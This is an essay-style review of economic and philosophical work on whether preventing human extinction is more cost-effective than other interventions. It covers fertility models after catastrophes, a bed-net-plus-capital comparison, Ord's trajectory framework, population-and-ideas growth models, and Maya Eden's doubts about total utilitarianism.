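To find out which effect is stronger, Alexandrie and Eden calibrated the model, taking the costs of children and most of the preference parameters from Cordoba (2015). They assumed no technological progress and chose α so that population would be constant without a shock. When a shock kills less than about 13% of people, population partly recovers. Above 13%, the substitution effect is stronger and the long-run loss is proportionally larger than the initial one. The ratio of the long-run loss to the initial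 loss is highest for a shock of roughly 35%, at just under 2.4 according to a forum summary of the published chapter, *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective*. At that ratio, a pandemic that killed 35% of people would eventually leave the world with over 80% fewer people. The ratio has to fall for the largest shocks because the long-run loss cannot exceed 100%. For the pandemic that kills half of humanity, the ratio is above 1 but cannot exceed 2.

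Alexandrie and Eden warn that this shows only that some risks *could* have a ratio above 1. The warning is justified, because no modern economy has lost a third of its people while keeping all its capital, so the calibration cannot be checked against a real case.

### Could Malthusian conditions return?

Of the three models, only the Malthusian one clearly supports Recovery, and it describes modern fertility poorly. Since the industrial revolution, people have become far richer and have had fewer children. Technology and capital have made natural resources so much more productive that they no longer limit population.

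They might do so again. If a tendency to have many children passes from parents to children, large families will make up a growing share of humanity, perhaps until resources run short. Alexandrie and Eden also consider a route through artificial intelligence, in which machine labour and other capital grow rapidly for a long time until energy or land runs out. Korinek and Stiglitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2018), speculated about how to save humanity from such a "Malthusian destiny". In the model in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026), demand for energy, including AI's, eventually outgrows what Earth can supply. The model leaves out population, so it can't show whether people would have more children until they reached the same limit.

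On the other side, Alexandrie and Eden cite Arenberg and colleagues, who argue that inherited differences in fertility do not guarantee continued population growth. Fertility is already below replacement in many rich and middle-income countries. In a companion chapter, *Depopulation and Longtermism*, Geruso and Spears worry that, contrary to Malthusian fears, the population could shrink for generations until only a few hundred million people are left.

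Alexandrie and Eden leave the question open. They think their challenge is strongest if fertility stays low or the background risk of extinction is high, and weaker if population will eventually be limited by resources.

Even then, the other half of the long-run argument faces a problem. If resources limit population, protecting or adding to those resources can raise it permanently. Preventing the permanent loss of farmland, for example, has a ratio of 1 if farmland is the limiting resource. For a civilisation that spreads between galaxies, the limit is the number of galaxies it can reach. Because the universe is expanding, each year of delay puts 2 × 10⁻⁸ per cent of the reachable universe permanently out of reach. Under Malthusian assumptions, avoiding a year's delay is worth as much as removing a one-in-five-billion chance of extinction. That is a small benefit, and Alexandrie and Eden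 acknowledge that earlier studies generally found reducing extinction risk far more cost-effective than speeding up expansion into space.

### When capital is destroyed too

The result they consider most robust needs no calibration. Suppose a nuclear war kills half the population and destroys half the capital. Each survivor has as much capital as before, and under constant returns to scale output also halves, so wages and wealth per person do not change. In standard fertility models, parents decide how many children to have based on their own wages and wealth, not on the size of the population. They therefore have as many children as they would have had without the war, and population stays 50% lower permanently. The long-term value ratio is 1, the same as for extinction.

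| Model | Ratio when half the people die and capital survives | Ratio in an all-factor shock |
|---|---|---|
| Social norms | 1 | 1 |
| Malthusian | near 0 | 1, if natural resources shrink equally |
| Barro-Becker | between 1 and 2 | 1 |

Because of the condition in the Malthusian row, the result holds across all three models only for wars that also ruin the land, which excludes most wars one can imagine. A war that flattened cities but spared farmland would leave the survivors with more land each, and population would recover. Alexandrie and Eden also set aside the effect of population size on technological progress, which could make the survivors poorer even with the same capital per person.

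Their models suggest that the long-run damage from a catastrophe depends heavily on whether it destroys capital. Surprisingly, in the Barro-Becker calibration, a pandemic that kills 35% of people does more damage than a war that kills 35% and destroys 35% of the capital, because only the pandemic makes labour scarce relative to capital and children more expensive.

### Bed nets and $40,000 of capital

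Alexandrie and Eden use an example to answer the possible objection that nobody can buy protection against a shock that hits people and capital equally. In the example, a donor saves lives with insecticide-treated bed nets, which protect people from malaria, and gives each person saved as much capital as the average person in the world has.

Alexandrie and Eden put the cost of saving a life with bed nets at about $5,000, following the charity evaluator GiveWell. World income is about $12,000 per person, and about a third of it, $4,000, goes to capital. If capital has to earn 5% for investors and another 5% to cover depreciation, that $4,000 is 10% of the capital stock, which is therefore $40,000 per person. Saving a life and supplying this capital costs $45,000, so $100 pays for about 0.0022 of a life. With 8 billion people alive, that is a permanent proportional increase in population of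 0.0022/(8 × 10⁹). Alexandrie and Eden multiply this by 10²⁴, the expected number of future lives in Greaves and MacAskill's *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), and get 2.75 × 10¹¹ additional future lives.

So $100 spent on the bed-net package adds 275 billion future lives. Greaves and MacAskill had estimated 200 million for $100 spent on preventing pandemics and 300,000 for asteroid detection. The bed-net package therefore adds more than 1,000 times as many lives per $100 as preventing pandemics.

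The price of bed nets hardly affects the result, because nearly all the money in the package goes on capital. According to its *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026), GiveWell approved $276 million in May 2026 for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and expected them to prevent 67,000 deaths, or about $4,100 per death prevented. At that price, the package would cost only 2% less. Bed nets without the capital would do more per dollar than the package if even an eighth of the population they added were permanent.

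Alexandrie and Eden caution against taking the figure literally. For it to be accurate, the Barro-Becker model would have to hold for as long as humanity exists, even if cloning, mind uploading or something else changes how people reproduce. The capital would also have to come from money that people would otherwise have consumed, and the returns on it would have to go to those whose lives the nets saved. They admit that this programme is unusual and perhaps politically impractical, and they do not claim that it is among the best uses of money. They use the example only to show that an intervention other than reducing extinction risk can be cost-effective because it permanently changes population.

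The 10²⁴ figure has a deeper problem. Greaves and MacAskill base it on Malthusian scenarios, in which civilisation runs at its carrying capacity, the largest population its resources can support. In such a future, saving a life today makes no lasting difference to population, while preventing extinction still does. The calculation therefore combines the population size from a Malthusian model with a lasting effect of saving a life that the model rules out.

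### Where the framework and the calculation disagree

The thousandfold advantage also conflicts with the framework earlier in the paper. Alexandrie and Eden do not work out what the estimates imply for people alive today, but it is easy to do from their numbers. If $100 of pandemic prevention saves 2 × 10⁸ of 10²⁴ future lives, it reduces the probability of extinction by 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. Multiplied by 8 billion people, that is 0.0000016 of a current life, or about $60 million for each current life saved. The same calculation for the other estimates gives:

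| Use of money | Future lives per $100 | Implied cost per current life |
|---|---|---|
| Bed nets plus capital | 275 billion | $45,000 |
| Pandemic prevention | 200 million | about $60 million |
| Asteroid detection | 300,000 | about $40 billion |
| AI safety | 1 trillion | $12,500 |

The long-term value ratio can guide donors only if policymakers have made the last column equal for all risks, and its values are far from equal. Pandemics and asteroids differ by a factor of almost 700, although both rows concern extinction and have a ratio of exactly 1. The bed-net package also has a ratio of 1, so its whole advantage over pandemic prevention comes from being cheaper per current life, a difference that the framework assumes does not exist.

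Each half of the paper can be right separately, but a donor cannot use both at once. If policymakers have equalised returns, the bed-net package is exactly as good as reducing extinction risk, so it cannot be 1,000 times better. If they have not, a donor who knows that a catastrophe has a ratio of 1 or even 2.4 cannot tell from this whether to spend money on it, because costs can differ by far more than that. The ratio still measures how lasting the damage would be compared with extinction, and the objection to Recovery does not depend on costs.

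The last row is Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for research and policy to make advanced AI safe, which Alexandrie and Eden leave out of their comparison. Alexandrie and Eden had some reason to omit it, since Greaves and MacAskill treat AI separately from extinction, on the grounds that a future controlled by AI could still be full of beings whose lives matter. The cost of $12,500 is over three times the figure for bed nets, and it applies only if the catastrophe would kill everyone alive. Greaves and MacAskill also say there is no hard quantitative evidence for AI safety work, and they base their estimate on the assumption that $1 billion would eliminate 1% of a 0.1% risk of catastrophe.

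The pandemic figure is not much more reliable. It is based on the assumption that spending $250 billion on health systems would reduce a 1-in-22,000 risk of extinction by 1%. Its source, Millett and Snyder-Beattie's *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017), contains risk estimates ranging from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50. At 1 in 50, the cost per current life falls to about $156,000, and the bed-net package is only three and a half times as good.

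Millett and Snyder-Beattie also point out that much of the money spent on preventing extinction would help against less extreme risks. If the $250 billion prevented about 5.6 million deaths in ordinary epidemics over the century, it would save current lives as cheaply as the bed-net package does. This is plausible for a programme to strengthen health systems around the world. But smaller outbreaks would then account for most of the lives saved, and how much saving those lives matters in the long run again depends on which model of fertility is right.

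## Objections, population size and non-utilitarian ethics, 2024 to 2026

Few people have responded to Alexandrie and Eden's chapter in print, and most responses are blog and forum posts. But other work, including some by Eden, bears on several of the chapter's assumptions.

### One dollar, many risks

The chapter treats each catastrophe as having a separate budget, but disease surveillance and vaccine stockpiles protect against pandemics of every size. Nobody can say how much money goes to small pandemics alone, so the rule that policymakers equalise returns across catastrophes cannot be applied.

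One way to repair the framework is to divide the money among hazards, such as pandemics and asteroids, whatever the size of the disaster. If the last dollar saves equally many current lives on every hazard, a donor who cares about all generations can rank hazards by an average of long-term value ratios:

$$\bar{L}=\sum_s w_s L_s$$

Here *L*ₛ is the ratio for a catastrophe of size *s*, and *w*ₛ is the share of the current lives saved that would otherwise have been lost in a catastrophe of that size. Suppose nine tenths of the current lives that a pandemic programme saves would have been lost in small outbreaks, and the rest in extinction. If fertility follows social norms, every ratio is 1 and so is the average. In the Malthusian model, small outbreaks have a ratio near 0, so the average is about 0.1.

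Most disasters kill far fewer than 13% of people, and in the Barro-Becker calibration shocks of that size have a ratio below 1. This does not by itself restore extinction's priority, because money meant to prevent extinction also prevents smaller disasters, so its average ratio isn't 1 either. The overlap makes the two kinds of spending more alike without changing which is better. Showing that extinction prevention comes out ahead would require knowing how the deaths from each hazard divide between large and small disasters. The bed-net package doesn't have this problem, because it does not work by making a disaster less likely.

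Alexandrie and Eden say in their forum summary that the long-run argument only requires the population to recover *partly* after a smaller catastrophe. This is easier to believe than full Recovery, but it also reduces the advantage of preventing extinction. If survivors eventually make up half of the loss, the ratio is 0.5 and preventing extinction is only twice as good.

### Bringing progress forward or scaling up the future

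Alexandrie and Eden also say that earlier studies favour reducing extinction risk over speeding up expansion into space. Whether those studies apply depends on what kind of change faster expansion is. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, another chapter of the same book, the philosopher Toby Ord pictures the future as a curve of the value humanity produces each year. The area under the curve is the value of the whole future, which equals *v̄*τ if the future lasts τ years and the average year has value *v̄*.

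Ord then asks how much value various small changes to the curve would add. In the table, *v*₀ is the value of a year now, *v*_τ is the value of a year at the end, and the end date is fixed.

| Change | What happens | Approximate value added |
|---|---|---|
| Advancement | Everything happens *d* years earlier | (*v*_τ − *v*₀)*d* |
| Speed-up | Progress runs faster by a factor γ | (*v*_τ − *v̄*)(1 − 1/γ)τ |
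| Gain | Every year improves by a fixed amount *g* | *g*τ |
| Enhancement | Every year improves by a proportion *h* | *hv̄*τ |
| Lower extinction risk | The chance of survival rises by a proportion *s* | *sv̄*τ |

Advancing progress by one year replaces a year at today's level with one at the final level. Everything in between happens a year earlier, so the benefit does not grow with the length of the future. If humanity could last a million years, Ord estimates that advancing progress by a year is worth roughly as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in humanity's chance of survival, and that improvement seems much easier to achieve.

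Progress may also change when humanity ends. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* gives the example of an invention that inevitably kills everyone soon after its discovery. If progress brings that invention forward by a year, humanity loses a year of existence and gets nothing in return.

As Ord notes, Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), one of the earlier studies that Alexandrie and Eden had in mind, was about an advancement. But if resources limit population, a year's delay in leaving for other galaxies reduces the population in every later year by one part in five billion. Avoiding the delay is therefore an enhancement, and its value grows with the length of the future. If the future lasts more than about five billion years, this effect is larger than that of a plain advancement.

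The conclusion still seems right, because preventing extinction costs less. Ord guesses that advancing all progress by a year might take a year's effort from everyone alive, or about $96 trillion at the world income in the bed-net example. On Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for pandemics, $100 million would reduce the risk of extinction by one in five billion, which is worth as much as advancing all progress by a year. Even if their estimate is a thousand times too optimistic, and speeding up space travel alone would cost a hundredth as much as speeding up all progress, preventing extinction would cost about a tenth as much for the same benefit.

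Ord's classification supports Alexandrie and Eden on bed nets. He counts a permanent proportional increase in population as an enhancement, at least for total utilitarians. The value of an enhancement has the same formula as the value of lowering extinction risk, so the better choice is whichever has the larger percentage effect per dollar. But Ord doubts that many enhancements are permanent, because the same improvement would often have happened later anyway, whereas extinction is irreversible by definition. For population, his doubt raises the same issue as the dispute over Recovery.

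Ord assumes, as do Alexandrie and Eden, that humanity can expect a long future if it avoids extinction now. *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, a forum post, argues instead that avoiding extinction now mostly leads to futures that are only slightly better, such as one where the last person dies in 2050 instead of 2049.

This is hard to believe as a general claim. A doctor who stops a healthy young patient's allergic reaction adds decades of life, not minutes, and diverting an asteroid would leave humanity's other prospects unchanged. The post is more convincing about dangers that persist, such as nuclear war, because a world that narrowly avoids one still has the weapons. If the post is right about these dangers, preventing extinction loses some of its value, while a permanent increase in population would still add people to the futures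 in which humanity survives for a long time.

### More people, more ideas

The result for all-factor shocks relies on constant returns to scale, meaning that half the people with half the capital and resources produce half as much. But fewer people also have fewer ideas. In *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size* (2024), Eden and Kevin Kuruc, an economist at the University of Texas at Austin, compared this effect with the benefit of sharing natural resources among fewer people.

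In their model, output is *Y* = *A F*(*N*, *K*, *E*), where *N* is the number of workers, *K* is capital, *E* is natural resources and *A* is productivity. *F* has constant returns to scale. Natural resources do not increase with population, so with productivity held fixed, a larger population is poorer per person. Productivity grows at the rate

$$\frac{\dot A}{A}=\alpha N^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}-\delta$$

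The parameter λ measures how much extra people add to the flow of ideas, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as knowledge accumulates. The parameter δ is the rate at which people forget old ideas or stop using them. With a constant population *N*, productivity stops growing when new ideas just replace lost ones. Productivity is then proportional to *N* raised to the power λ/β, so 1 per cent more people means λ/β per cent more productivity.

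Eden and Kuruc combine the two effects in an equation for the percentage change in income per person, *y*, when population is permanently 1% larger:

$$\frac{\partial \ln y}{\partial \ln N}=\frac{\lambda}{\beta}-\phi_E+\phi_K\frac{\partial \ln k}{\partial \ln N}$$

Here φ_E and φ_K are the shares of income that go to natural resources and capital, and *k* is capital per worker. They put φ_E at about 0.03 and λ/β at about 0.3, from a range of 0.2 to 0.5 that Bloom and colleagues (2020) estimated for the United States. If capital per worker stays the same, 1% more people raises income per person by about 0.27%. Richer economies usually accumulate more capital per worker, and if capital keeps pace with income, the figure is 0.45%.

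The result is positive because natural resources account for such a small share of world income. Energy, minerals, timber and farmland together have made up less than 5% of it for half a century, with no upward trend, even though the population doubled. Their share would have to rise about tenfold for the result to become negative.

Eden and Kuruc looked for ways this could happen. If resource use had to halve to be sustainable, the resource share would reach 30% only if the elasticity of substitution between resources and other inputs were below about a quarter. They infer an elasticity of about 1, because population and capital have grown much faster than resource use while the resource share has stayed flat. If population growth also destroyed resources, each 1% increase in population would have to destroy nearly 10% of them for this to happen. If new technology made only labour and capital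 more productive, the productivity effect would fall from 0.3 to 0.29.

The elasticity is the least certain of these numbers. The resource share could also have stayed flat because resources are hard to replace but inventors kept finding ways to use less of them, as Hassler and colleagues (2021) argue for fossil fuels. In that case the true elasticity would be lower, although a larger population would presumably produce more such inventions.

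Eden and Kuruc leave out climate change, mainly because population changes too slowly to affect it much. In one study they cite, a rise in fertility that nearly doubles the population by 2200 increases warming only from 4.17°C to 4.22°C, even with slow cuts in emissions. In *Low Fertility and Population Decline*, Kuruc (2026) argues that the evidence for environmental benefits of a smaller population is weaker than many people assume, and that an older electorate may be less willing to support long-term environmental policy. Geruso and Spears regard slower progress as a worse effect of depopulation than the strain on pensions and health care.

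In the abstract of the first version, Eden and Kuruc (2023) wrote that the relationship between population and income per person is positive. According to the 2024 abstract, *marginal* increases in population would likely lead to marginal increases in income. The change is sensible because the resource share could rise if the population became much larger than it has ever been.

### Does a proportional loss stay proportional?

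Eden and Kuruc do not discuss catastrophes, and one that kills half of humanity is far from marginal, but their numbers give a rough idea of what might follow. If a war killed half the population and destroyed half the capital but spared the land, each survivor would have more land. With a resource share of 3%, this would make survivors only about 2% richer at first, which would give them little reason to have more children. Because the smaller population would produce and maintain fewer ideas, income per person would eventually be about 17% lower than without the war.

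If fertility follows social norms, the lower income does not affect it, and the long-term value ratio is still 1. If people have fewer children when they are poorer, population and productivity fall further, and the ratio rises above 1. If they have more, as people in poorer countries do today, the population partly recovers. The chapter's most robust result is therefore exact only if productivity does not depend on population or fertility does not depend on income.

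The ratio also counts lives without considering how good they are. A total utilitarian would include the lower incomes of everyone born after the war in the loss, and would therefore judge the war somewhat worse than the ratio suggests.

However, Eden's co-author Kuruc gives a reason to doubt that fewer people at any one time means worse lives. *Population, Ideas, and the Speed of History* (Kuruc 2024) points out that a larger population brings both ideas and people into the world faster. If nobody forgets ideas and λ is 1, productivity in Eden and Kuruc's model depends only on population multiplied by time. A world with half as many people then takes twice as long to reach a given level of technology, but the same number of people have lived by then. The ten-billionth person born from now is therefore equally well off in both worlds, but is born later in the smaller one.

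So it matters what eventually ends human history. If the end has a fixed date, such as when the sun makes Earth uninhabitable, permanently halving the population halves the number of future lives. But if people depend on a fixed stock of resources and each person uses up the same amount, the stock limits how many people can ever live, as Eden and Kuruc note in an appendix. A smaller population then lasts longer but the total number of lives stays the same, so the war's long-term value ratio is close to 0 even if the population never recovers. Alexandrie and Eden's argument works only if the length of the future does not depend on population in this way.

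### Eden's doubts about utilitarianism

Alexandrie and Eden accepted the long-run argument's total utilitarianism in order to test the argument's other assumptions. Eden does not think total utilitarianism is the right theory for population policy. In the UBS Center's *Exploring the ethics of population and individual rights* (2025), she called utilitarianism an excellent guide to many policy questions but "ill-suited to address many of the complex policy issues we currently face". Her example is demographic change. A government that wants to raise the birth rate has to decide whether creating a new life is good in itself, how much the interests of people who may never exist should count, and whether people's right to make their own decisions about children limits what it may do.

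Eden's usual method does not answer these questions. She starts from impartiality and the Pareto principle, which favours changes that benefit people and harm nobody. She then adds consistency, meaning that if A is better than B and B is better than C, C cannot be better than A. She told Simpson that these conditions are undemanding separately but have far-reaching consequences together. Sometimes no policy satisfies every principle one would like to include. Eden thinks this is useful too, because policymakers then have to say which principle they would relax.

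Eden illustrated her method with a formula for how much a tax system should redistribute, in an interview with Le Goff (2025), *Maya Eden joins us as affiliated professor*. The formula follows from the Pareto principle and impartiality about incomes, and economists can estimate its parameters from surveys of household spending. Eden said that under reasonable assumptions there is only one correct way to judge the trade-off, and that it is "a matter of math, not opinion". This is true of the step from the principles to the formula, but the principles are open to dispute. For example, impartiality about incomes ignores the fact that someone with a serious illness may need more income than a healthy person.

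With a changing population, the three conditions conflict with a common intuition. Suppose Ann and Bob could have a child, Carl, whose life would be either good or excellent. Many people think that creating Carl would make the world neither better nor worse. If so, the world where his life is good and the world where it is excellent are each exactly as good as the world without him, and by consistency they are as good as each other. But the Pareto principle favours the world where his life is excellent, because Carl is better off there and nobody is worse off. Total utilitarianism avoids the contradiction by counting Carl's existence as an improvement. Another option is to say that some populations cannot be ranked against each other, but then a government gets no answer about whether to encourage births.

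Population ethics is one of three problems that Eden considers unresolved. Another is whether governments have special obligations to their own citizens, as parents do to their children, or whether a government such as Switzerland's should give everyone in the world equal weight. In their extinction framework, Alexandrie and Eden treat it as a fact that policymakers care only about people alive now. This focus might be partly justified if governments do have special obligations to the people they represent.

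Eden has yet to resolve how to account for individual decision rights. She gives the example of someone from a very religious family who wants to live a secular life, which would deeply upset the family. It might be better overall if that person stayed religious, but the choice is still theirs. Normative economics usually ranks outcomes and recommends the best one, which leaves no room for the distinction between what is best overall and what a person has the right to choose. Eden had already encountered a version of this problem in her paper on discounting, where respecting people's choices about their own savings conflicted with treating ages and generations equally.

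Eden's work with the economist Paolo Piacquadio added to her doubts. They asked whether people's opinions about redistribution should affect how much takes place, and found that even weak ethical preferences strongly restrict which policy can be best. Eden told Le Goff that she finds this uncomfortable because it makes what is right depend on what people happen to believe. She pointed out that, not long ago, some people thought slavery was acceptable. She called the result a paradox that made her question the foundations of normative economics.

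Eden says she has derived the tax formula and the paradox, but her work on non-utilitarian population policy is still mostly a plan. The European Research Council is funding "Non-Utilitarian Perspectives on Population Policy", which Simpson described in 2026 as Eden's next project. It starts from the observation that population ethics has mainly recognised two values, the number of people and how well they live. Many people also find meaning in their roles in families, communities, institutions and social movements, and Eden wants economists to include such things when they evaluate population policy. She also holds a Swiss National Science Foundation grant for "Non-Consequentialist Approaches to Normative Economics", meaning approaches that do not judge a choice by its outcome alone.

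These values will not be easy to put into a formula. Eden told Simpson that when policymakers ask whether she can include the preservation of biodiversity, she has to answer "Not yet".

Giving up total utilitarianism would also change the comparison between bed nets and reducing extinction risk. If creating new people has no value in itself, the billions of future lives no longer count for either. A donor would then compare only the cost of saving one person alive today, which is about $5,000 with bed nets and $60 million with pandemic prevention on Greaves and MacAskill's figures. The donor would no longer need the $40,000 of capital to keep the population permanently larger.

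A theory that values families, institutions and traditions might restore Parfit's gap between a catastrophe that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone, even if the population never recovered from the smaller catastrophe. Many families, institutions and traditions would survive a war that killed half of humanity, though damaged, while extinction would end them all.
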